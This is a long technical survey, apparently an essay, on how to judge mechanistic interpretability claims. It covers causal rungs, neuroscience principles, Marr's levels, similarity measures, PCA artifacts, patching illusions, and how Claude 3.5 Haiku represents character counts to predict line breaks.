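This reply is only partly convincing. The weights and the input determine the whole run, so for a question about the raw activations there are no background factors to infer, and the rerun gives an exact answer. If the model picks its next word at random, researchers can fix that choice too.

Whether a component counts as necessary can depend on what researchers hold fixed when they test it. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that when researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly compensate. The head may therefore look dispensable if those components are free to react, but essential if researchers freeze them at their original values. Both results are exact and repeatable, but they answer different questions, so researchers have to specify what stays fixed. The same difficulty arises if we ask what would have happened had the model represented the line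 as 30 characters long, since many different activations could correspond to 30.

Joshi and colleagues leave two research questions open. They ask when patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answers in transformers, and whether anyone can construct tasks on which the two provably differ.

### How often the wording outruns the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assigned each claim two rungs, one for its method and one for its wording. They counted "predicts" as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and both "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 41.1%, as when a paper describes the result of a patching experiment as "the circuit", and two rungs for 12.4%, as when a paper uses a probe result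 to say what the model "encodes". Claims in abstracts were no worse than those in the rest of the papers.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the original annotation, with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from the same instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% in DeepSeek V3's annotations to 65.6% in Mistral Large's. Opus 4.5 found a gap in only 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. Agreement between the models is weak evidence of accuracy, since they learned from the same literature and may share its biases.

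The coding rules also affect the result. The annotators treated "may encode" like "encodes", and read "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even where it may just be a name. Excluding gaps that depend only on these conventions lowers the share to 47.0%. The annotators' instructions also put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts it on the associational rung. By the checklist, a probe result worded as "encodes" has no gap.

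The figure of roughly one half is therefore uncertain. Joshi and colleagues say it measures how readers might misunderstand a claim and shouldn't count against the underlying findings. They read "encodes" in two ways, which is good evidence that the field's vocabulary isn't settled.

### Six principles from neuroscience

Pearl's ladder puts very different discoveries on the same rung, because learning that a component matters, what it does and how it works with others may all require interventions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate these discoveries in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, using principles P0 to P5, which they draw from the history of brain research.

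P0, which applies to all the others, is that any inference about a mechanism depends partly on how researchers measured it. For instance, activation patching can give different results depending on how they corrupt the prompt and which metric they use.

P1 is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, whether it is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a whole population. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to those variables, so a search for selective neurons alone would have missed this information.

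P2 separates the information a system contains from the information it uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people will categorise it.

Under P3, showing that a component matters isn't enough to show what it does. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect isn't a reliable guide to the region's own function.

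P4 concerns how components depend on each other rather than the roles of single components. Li and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to plan a movement and wait. When they briefly silenced a planning area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Either hemisphere could therefore maintain the plan, and the connection between them allowed one to restore the other.

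P5 is to look for what stays the same across conditions or implementations, then reconsider the unit chosen under P1. In language models, researchers have found circuits whose algorithms remain fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carry them out change. Sparse autoencoders trained independently may learn different individual features but occupy reproducible subspaces. The algorithm or the subspace may then be a better unit of explanation than the component or the feature.

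P5 comes closest to Bassi and Tomar's suggestion about shared motifs but supports a different conclusion. For Hu and colleagues, invariance helps show which description of a network is worth giving. It doesn't show that the stable structure serves a general procedure. Passing P5 also doesn't make up for failing P2, since ten models could all contain the same decodable shape without using it. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to move back and forth between the principles, and a single study may address only a few.

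### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some format, such as decimals, and adds them from the rightmost digit, carrying as it goes. At the implementational level, it does this with gears or silicon. For sums below 1,000, a pocket calculator and a printed table of answers match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level.

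No level of description is better than another, and He and colleagues argue that a full account needs all three. They think interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. Researchers studying deception, for example, can look for the circuits responsible, but they also need to define deception in an AI system and say when a model could be capable of it.

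Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, add a fourth level for primitives, the basic operations and representations from which a system builds its algorithms. Their example is factual recall. At the computational level, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and the task is to supply the missing attribute. One possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, with capitals, and with the pair, then combines the scores and picks the highest. The primitive could be a key-value memory, the kind of lookup that MLP layers use to link the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco.

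Findings at one level constrain the others. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues (2024) found that changing those layers was not always an effective way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier work may have misdescribed what the layers do, because nobody had specified the whole process that produces the answer.

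Researchers define the implementational level differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify it with the network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that runs them, and say we already know essentially all there is to know about it. Vilas and colleagues include the question of which parts to divide the network into, which is far from settled. The claim that we understand a network's implementation is therefore close to trivial under the first definition and a major scientific claim under the second.

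Marr's levels don't require a mechanism to recur. Vilas and colleagues recommend testing recurrence separately, by checking whether an explanation holds for different kinds of fact, models with different random starting weights, and larger models. They also note that key-value memories appear across many tasks and models. A paper by He and colleagues lists the universality of features and circuits across models among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. If researchers assume universality, they can't also cite it as evidence without testing it first.

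### Scoring how well an explanation fits

A common test of an explanation is whether it gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and propose a stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer. A table of sums could be behaviourally faithful to a calculator, but its steps would not match the calculator's.

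Causal abstraction tests the steps by intervention. Researchers write down a simple causal model with a few named variables and propose where in the activations each variable is located. For line-breaking, a simple model might have the current count c, the length of the next word n and the line width w, and predict a break when

c + 1 + n > w

For the line that ends just before "aluminum", c is 42, n is 8 and w is 50, so the left side is 51 and the simple model predicts a break. In an interchange intervention, the researchers take the part of the activation that supposedly holds c from another text, where the count is 30, and insert it into this run. The left side of the simple model falls to 39, so the network should stop predicting a break. The score is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of texts, in which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

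This is more demanding than ordinary patching, where any change in the output may count as an effect. Researchers can also use an optimiser to find the subspace for each variable, a method called distributed alignment search. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used it to match the language model Alpaca-7B to causal models with two true-or-false variables. Joshi and colleagues still count the evidence as interventional, because the score describes a pattern across pairs of inputs rather than the background factors behind a single run.

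Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a high score can mislead if the optimiser has found a spurious match. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical work in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. The more freedom researchers have in choosing where a variable is located, the more easily they can make a simple model fit.

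Researchers can use compact proofs to grade an explanation of a network by what it helps them prove. Suppose they want to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network that adds numbers modulo 113. They could run all 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, which would give the exact accuracy but no insight into the network. With a good explanation, they can instead argue from the weights that whole groups of sums must be correct. The better the explanation, the shorter the proof of a given bound can be. Where the explanation is vague or wrong, they have to assume the worst case, which lowers the accuracy they can guarantee.

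Checking every case always gives the strongest bound, so researchers have to judge a proof by both its length and the strength of its bound. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check, so any broad guarantee would have to rest on an explanation of how the model works. A valid proof still wouldn't show that this explanation was the only one that could support it.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

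Lin and Liu argue that such scores can't replace a statement of assumptions. When researchers patch a component and the output changes, they can credit that component only if the effect doesn't run through a parallel pathway. When they explain behaviour with the features of a sparse autoencoder, they assume those features are the model's own units. In one of the papers that Lin and Liu examined, Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched a direction that seemed to carry a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but a direction at right angles to it produced the same change.

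For their audit, Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. None tested whether those assumptions were false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. Only the remaining two clearly separated them, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

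Lin and Liu didn't choose the papers at random, and only one person coded them. In an extension to 30 papers, two people found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. This result adds little, because they worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which wouldn't show a section of the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Agreement on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions was low. Lin and Liu take that as a sign that the papers were unclear, but their categories may have been unclear too.

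The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods had made the results impossible to compare. Clearer statements of method and assumptions might have revealed this sooner. Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy and assumptions behind it. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it, and to explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

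### Judging by usefulness instead

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by what it lets people do. Joshi and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose choosing tasks where success would advance a larger goal, then measuring progress by results on those tasks. This approach has a clear advantage over internal scores such as reconstruction error, which can look good without revealing much about what a model has learned. It also doesn't require agreement on what a concept or a mechanism is. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge practical successes of this kind, including concepts from a chess system that helped grandmasters improve.

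They object that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the original data hadn't determined which features would generalise, and that an identifiability analysis could have predicted the failure.

A pragmatist could answer that testing on new data would also have exposed the failure, with less theory. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing addresses part of the problem, and that they have yet to show that their framework predicts failures in advance. For now, the pragmatic approach seems reasonable when people can test a tool under the conditions where they will use it. It helps less when they can't, or when they want to know why the same shape appears in two models.

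Few of these approaches include invariance across tasks or models, and most that do treat it as a separate test.

| Scale or approach | What it grades | Invariance across tasks or models |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's ladder, with identifiability (Joshi and colleagues) | Whether the evidence is of the right kind for a claim, and whether it leaves only one answer | Not part of the rungs; a separate question, transportability, covers transfer to new settings and models |
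| P0 to P5 (Hu and colleagues) | Which step from observation to mechanism a study has justified | Yes, in P5 |
| Marr's levels (Vilas and colleagues; He and colleagues) | Which question a description answers | Not part of the levels; Vilas and colleagues add tests across inputs, starting weights and model sizes |
| Explanatory faithfulness (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | How closely an explanation's steps match the network's | No; it applies to one model on one range of inputs |
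| Causal abstraction | How often a simple causal model predicts the effect of a swap | No; each score belongs to one network and one proposed model |
| Compact proofs | How short a proof, and how strong a bound, an explanation allows | No; each proof covers one set of weights on one task |
| Disclosure of assumptions (Lin and Liu) | Whether authors state and test what their causal claims depend on | No, unless the claim itself extends across tasks or models |
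| The pragmatic view | Success on a chosen task | Only if the chosen task tests it |

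## What a geometric motif is, and when two motifs are the same

Researchers have to specify what recurs before they can test whether a finding holds across tasks or models. "The same geometric motif" could mean only that two sets of centroids both form a loop, or it could mean that two tasks use the same attention heads for the same purpose. Showing that both sets form a loop doesn't establish the stronger claim about attention heads.

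### From a variable to a shape

A geometric motif is a map from the values of a variable to points in activation space that preserves some of the variable's structure. Any map that sends different values to different points preserves the fact that they differ, so the definition excludes little unless researchers specify which structure must be preserved, such as the order of the values, the distances between them, or only which values are neighbours.

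Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley develop a version of this idea in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, and ask whether a model's activations have the same shape, allowing for stretching and bending. In one embedding model, colours and dates of the year each formed a rough loop, matching the colour wheel and the calendar. Years lay along a curve in almost exactly chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99).

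A straight line suits a quantity that can be larger or smaller, such as temperature. A network can compare two values on a line with a single weighted sum. But it can't pick out a value in the middle this way, because whatever the weights, the sum is largest at one of the ends.

On a curve, such as an arc of a circle, every value is the furthest point in some direction. A later component can then respond more strongly to a count of 42 than to 41 or 43. This suits counts whose exact value matters, though a curve takes up more dimensions than a straight line.

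A circle suits a variable that repeats. With T values in the cycle, it places value v at

f(v) = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

For days of the week, T is 7, so Sunday is next to Monday, and moving forward two days is always the same rotation. A helix adds a third coordinate that grows steadily with v, which suits numbers because their size and last digit can both matter. If T is 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported helical representations of numbers in language models.

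A simplex suits categories with no order, because every corner is equally far from every other. It is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) describes earlier work in which a classifier's categories formed a simplex late in training. Points between the corners can also represent probabilities. A point that is 70% one corner, 20% another and 10% a third would represent those probabilities for the three categories.

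### The points and the curve between them

Researchers measure centroids for a limited set of values, then draw a curve through them. Several teams have found that language models arrange the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the positions between the days stand for anything.

They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations along it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured how strongly small changes to an activation affected a late layer. This sensitivity was lowest around the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the circle like spokes.

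Gupta and colleagues tested whether the circle of days is continuous, so that late Monday evening might fall between Monday and Tuesday. They prompted the model with 22 different clock hours on each day. Later hours shifted the activation towards the next day by at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. The activation varied with clock time mainly along a separate axis, at 88° to the plane of the circle. Moving activations outside that plane, in the direction that separates early from late, changed the model's predicted hour by one to two hours, while moving them the same distance around the circle changed it by less than 0.02 hours.

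Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation along one day's spoke towards the centre of the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps either.

The evidence from sensitivity is less secure than the rest. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, and that part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. Days are also separate categories, so a continuous variable might behave differently. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues moved activations along curves for variables such as colour and temperature, and the model's outputs changed smoothly. That result isn't decisive, because Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes on the weekday circle when they intervened close to the output,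 where a change in the activation feeds almost directly into the next-token scores.

Seven points with empty gaps between them still form a motif, because they preserve the cyclic order of the days of the week. But they preserve less structure than a continuous circle would, so two motifs called "circles" may differ in whether they are continuous.

### Five grades of sameness

Two motifs can be the same to different degrees. From weakest to strongest, the main grades are:

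| Grade | What the two motifs share | How to measure it | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | The number of separate pieces and loops | Betti numbers | Distances, and the order of the values |
| Shape | Relative distances between values | Correlated distance matrices, Procrustes distance, linear CKA | The directions that hold the shape |
| Subspace | Directions in activation space | Principal angles | The neurons, heads or features involved |
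| Components | Neurons, heads or features | Overlap or one-to-one matching | What the components do in each task |
| Causal role | The effect on the output | Swaps between tasks, or the same causal model for both | Behaviour on untested inputs |

Betti numbers count features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. The number b₀ counts separate pieces and b₁ counts loops. A line, an arc and a helix each have b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 0, while a circle has b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 1. Centroids are separate points with no loops of their own, so researchers use persistent homology. They connect every pair of points closer than some distance r, fill in every triangle whose three sides are present, and track the loops that appear and disappear as r grows. For seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a loop appears when r reaches 0.87 and disappears at 1.95. A loop that lasts this long is unlikely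 to come from small errors in the points. But the method ignores labels, so a circle with the weekdays in a scrambled order gets the same result as one in calendar order.

To compare shapes, researchers put the centroids of one motif into a matrix X, with one row per value, and those of the other into a matrix Y, with the values in the same order. They subtract the mean row from each. One approach is to measure the distance between every pair of values in X, do the same in Y, and correlate the two lists:

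r = corr(‖x_i − x_j‖, ‖y_i − y_j‖), over all pairs i < j

This is a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA). Bassi and Tomar use 1 − r as a "twist score" to measure how much an attention head rearranges the centroids it reads.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the points remain after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖XQ − Y‖ = (‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)^½

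Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If researchers first scale both matrices to size 1, the squared distance runs from 0 to 2, as Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score between 0 and 1:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

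All three measures treat two motifs as identical if they differ only by rotation and scale, provided researchers rescale the motifs before using Procrustes distance. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list more than thirty measures and the differences each one ignores. A score can be high even when the shapes differ in an important way. For example, the distance matrices of ten evenly spaced points on a straight line and ten on a half circle correlate at 0.98. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns for similar reasons that a rise in one score doesn't show that two representations have converged in every respect.

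Researchers can guard against this with several measures. *Context Is King* (2026) did so for eight language models, with prompts that imposed a circular order on a set of concepts. Models whose distances better matched a circle also had cleaner rings in PCA plots (a rank correlation of 0.93) and were more accurate about which items were neighbours (0.83). Eight models are a small sample, and these correlations don't show that any of the models used its ring to answer.

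Shape scores also don't depend on where a shape lies. Suppose one task places its values at (cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0) and another places the same values at (0, 0, cos θ, sin θ). The circles have the same shape and size, so their distance matrices correlate at 1, their CKA is 1 and their Procrustes distance is 0. But they lie in orthogonal planes that share no direction, so researchers could erase one circle without changing the other.

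Principal angles detect the difference. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the angles come from the singular values σ_k of UᵀV:

cos θ_k = σ_k(UᵀV)

An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction. Two planes share none if both angles between them are 90°, as they are for the two circles. In a high-dimensional space, even unrelated subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space typically meet at about 88°, so an angle of 70° would be very unlikely by chance.

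Principal angles can compare two motifs only if both are in the same space, and two models with different architectures have no axes in common. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image classifiers that represent the same Persian cat, one with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048. It describes methods that use shared examples to translate between such models. Researchers could learn a translation from inputs unrelated to counting, then check whether it maps one model's counting curve onto the other's. This would be a stricter test than Procrustes distance, which uses the rotation that best fits the curves being compared.

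Researchers can compare components by listing the attention heads or features that matter most in each task and counting how many appear on both lists. Here too they need a chance baseline, because two unrelated lists of 20 heads from a model with 200 will share two heads on average. For neurons in different networks, Klabunde and colleagues describe measures based on the best one-to-one match.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that shape scores can reveal little about components. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra penalty that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. Compared with the ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA, against baselines of 0.958 and 0.976. A measure of how the neurons were organised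 fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The penalty targeted this organisation, so the drop is unsurprising, but the RSA and CKA scores did not reflect it. The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%).

Almudévar and Ortega's *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In their experiments, highly similar representations were also functionally similar, although functionally similar representations often had low similarity scores. The two papers are compatible because Almudévar and Ortega's functional similarity concerns the task-relevant information in a representation, and two networks could contain the same information but organise their neurons differently.

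In the strongest grade of sameness, two motifs play the same causal role. Within one network, researchers can test this with an interchange intervention, which moves the count from one task into the other. If the second task's output changes as though its own count had changed, the two tasks can use the same representation. Across networks, researchers can test whether the same simple causal model predicts the effects of swaps in each network.

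A shared causal role doesn't require a shared shape, so the grades are only roughly a ladder. Suppose a layer passes a vector h to a layer with weights W, which computes Wh. If the first layer instead produces Ah, and the next uses the weights WA⁻¹, the result is the same:

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

If A stretches one axis threefold, a circle becomes an ellipse but the output doesn't change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks built only from linear layers. When the networks' internal similarities were free to vary, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. RSA tracked function reliably only when constraints on the networks forced a unique pattern of similarities. Whether two models' shapes match or differ is therefore weak evidence about whether they compute the same way.

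### How measurement can create a motif

Suppose a variable has eleven values. The centroids for ten of them are each 1 unit from the origin, along ten perpendicular axes. Every pair of these ten is equally far apart, so their arrangement gives them no order. The eleventh centroid is 10 units from the origin along an axis of its own.

The total squared deviation from the mean is the sum of the squared lengths, minus 11 times the squared length of the mean:

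(10 × 1² + 10²) − 11 × (110/121) = 100

The first principal component points from the group of ten towards the outlier. The squared distance between the outlier and the centre of the group is 100.1, and the component accounts for 10/11 of that, or 91 units. The other 9 units of variation are spread equally over nine other components, for a total of 100. The first component therefore explains 91% of the variance, so the arrangement passes a test that requires 90% even though it contains no ordered curve.

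Another common summary fails in the same way. The effective dimension that Yadav uses, also called the participation ratio, combines the variances λ_i along all the components:

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i² = 100² / (91² + 9 × 1²) ≈ 1.2

The ten points other than the outlier have an effective dimension of 9. Checking the order of the points along the first component helps, but not enough. If the outlier is the first value in the series and the other ten are tied along the component, the rank correlation between the values and their positions is still 0.5.

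An outlier can also make two different motifs look alike. If the eleventh centroid stays where it is and an ordered line 1 unit long replaces the group of ten, the distance matrices of the old and new arrangements correlate above 0.99, because the long distances to the outlier dominate both matrices.

Bassi and Tomar take a first component that explains at least 90% of the variance as their sign of a one-dimensional manifold. A large outlier can also meet this threshold, which may be what happened with their bracket-depth centroids, where one value stands apart from the rest. They caution that high variance on the first component isn't sufficient evidence, but their claim that it is necessary is too strong, because a circle is one-dimensional and its first component explains only half the variance. The threshold is better at detecting straightness, or a large outlier, than one-dimensionality.

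PCA can also produce curves and waves from data that merely change smoothly. Shinn (2023) found that PCA extracts oscillations from smooth signals that don't oscillate. In a commentary on that study, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show three data sets, including a line drawing of a dinosaur, that share the same principal components. If neighbouring values have similar activations, and the similarity fades steadily with distance, the leading components tend to be slow waves. The first is roughly half a wave across the range of values, the next a full wave, and so on. Plotting the first against the second gives a horseshoe, and adding the third twists it.

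Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found such a shape in votes from the US House of Representatives. They measured how often 401 members disagreed over 669 votes in 2005, and mapped the members with a close relative of PCA. Each party formed a horseshoe. They then proved that legislators evenly spaced along a straight left-to-right line would produce this shape when only the distances between close neighbours are reliable. The order along the horseshoe can therefore be real even when the underlying variable is a straight line.

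A neural network's activations may contain a curve that the network uses, as experiments on the character count indicate. But the curve's bend is poor evidence that the network uses it, because almost any smoothly varying representation would bend. Finding horseshoes in several tasks may therefore show only that each task has a variable whose neighbouring values have similar activations.

Some patterns are harder to explain as waves that PCA produces from smooth data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) gives two signs of such waves: each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. In a network trained on nuclear physics, the main components of the embeddings for proton numbers instead separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this, because it would place neighbouring numbers close together.

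### Controls for a motif

To test whether the centroids lie on a curve at all, researchers leave some out, fit a curve to the rest and check whether it passes near the missing ones. With sixty values evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint between a value's two neighbours misses that value by about 5% of the gap between adjacent values. In the group of ten unordered centroids above, the midpoint of two values misses a third by 87% of the gap, so the test would easily show that they don't lie on a curve.

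Shuffling the labels tests whether the order could be due to chance. The shortest closed route through Gupta and colleagues' seven weekday centroids follows the calendar, which is only one of 360 possible circular orders. A simple shuffle is too weak a control for a variable such as the character count, because it destroys the smoothness of the data along with the labels, so even a curve that came only from smoothness would pass the test. A better control shifts all the labels on each line of text by a random amount, wrapping around at the end, so that most neighbouring tokens keep neighbouring labels.

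Untrained networks show how much of a pattern comes from the input and the analysis. A transformer with random weights still produces different activations for different tokens, so centroids can separate without learning if the token largely determines the variable. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A motif that appears only after training passes this control, but it may still reflect word statistics more than any computation.

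Researchers also need to look at single tokens, since averaging can hide a great deal. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and plotted each one separately. Tokens for the same day were typically scattered over 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find out why, they substituted the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clear clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from the context, which shifted all seven days together. The centroids gave a fair picture of the arrangement here, but the researchers had to examine single tokens to establish that.

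### When patching a subspace misleads

Patching is meant to test whether a network uses a motif, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a is −1 or +1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later part of the network uses it. The output equals b, which is always 0 on normal inputs, so the feature normally has no effect on the output.

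A researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction in which a and b increase together. The original activation is (−1, 0) and the activation from the other input is (+1, 0). Replacing the diagonal part of the first with that of the second gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The inputs differ in a, and the patch converts that difference into a change in b that would never normally occur, so the output jumps from 0 to 1. Patching a alone or b alone would have no effect. Seeing the jump, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the feature to the output.

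Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They argued that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their interventions. Given this reply, it is unsafe to dismiss an explanation merely because its direction can be split into an unread part and an unused part. The example still shows that a successful patch can give the wrong account of normal behaviour, so it is worth patching the parts separately and checking whether the patched activations resemble naturally occurring ones.

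The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because the search can find the diagonal. Bassi and Tomar instead choose their directions by applying PCA to centroids, which in the example would select a, because b never varies. They also patch random directions and show that disturbing the same number of arbitrary dimensions doesn't have the same effect. But they measure a probe's accuracy, and a probe trained on the example's activation would read the feature from a and fail once a was patched, even though a never affects the output.

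## Ordered quantities on curves: five tasks, four models

Gurnee and colleagues used interventions to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its curve of character counts to break lines. They also traced how the model builds the count and compares it with the line width. Bassi and Tomar then looked for similar geometry in four other tasks and three smaller models, but offered much less evidence that the models use it.

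### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the end of a line

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly.

Attention heads in the first layer start the count. At the beginning of a line, each of these heads attends to the last line break. After a few tokens, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead, and the timing of this switch differs between heads. One head switches after about four tokens. While it attends to the break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Once it no longer does, its output favours a count of about 40, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually short or long. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five first-layer heads together predict the count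 with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. Spacing 150 counts evenly along a line would require either enormous activations or gaps too small to tell neighbouring counts apart, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Bending the line through six dimensions keeps neighbours distinct without needing either, but it also produces what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, in which the similarity between two counts' activations falls below zero as the counts move apart, then partly recovers. They show that ringing happens whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions, so it is weak evidence of what the curve is for.

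The ten features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches resemble place cells, neurons that fire when a mammal is in a particular spot. The stretches widen as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar stretches with dictionaries of three sizes, so the division doesn't seem to depend on dictionary size.

Haiku stores the line width on the line-break tokens, where another family of features records how many characters separate each break from the one before. An attention head at the current token can then compare the count there with the width at the break. Its attention score is a dot product:

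score = (W_Q h_current) · (W_K h_break)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. To see why a curve helps, suppose that the count i and the width w each lie on a circle, and that each extra character turns the point by an angle α. If the head turns the count forward by five characters, the score is proportional to

cos(α(w − i − 5))

This peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width lay on straight lines, the head could do little more than multiply them, and the product would keep rising instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

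Gurnee and colleagues call this operation twisting, and the heads that perform it boundary heads. They trained one probe for each count and each width and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count and a width never exceeded about 0.25. After a boundary head applied its query and key matrices, each count had a similarity near 1 with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

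A single boundary head can give similar outputs at two different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end, so Haiku uses several with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a curve on which each distance has its own place. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in this second curve.

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. At the end of the aluminum line, 8 characters remain and the word needs 9 with its space, so the model should start a new line. This arrangement lets a flat boundary separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from averaged activations and tested it on individual tokens. In 91% of comparisons, a token followed by a line break scored higher than one that wasn't.

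They intervened on the number of characters remaining as well as the count. Removing the two-dimensional subspace worsened predictions mainly where a line break came next, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the probability of a break.

They also used their account to design an input that would disrupt the model's line-break prediction. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly looked like code. This is good evidence for the account, because a description of the curve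 alone would not have predicted which strings would disrupt the prediction.

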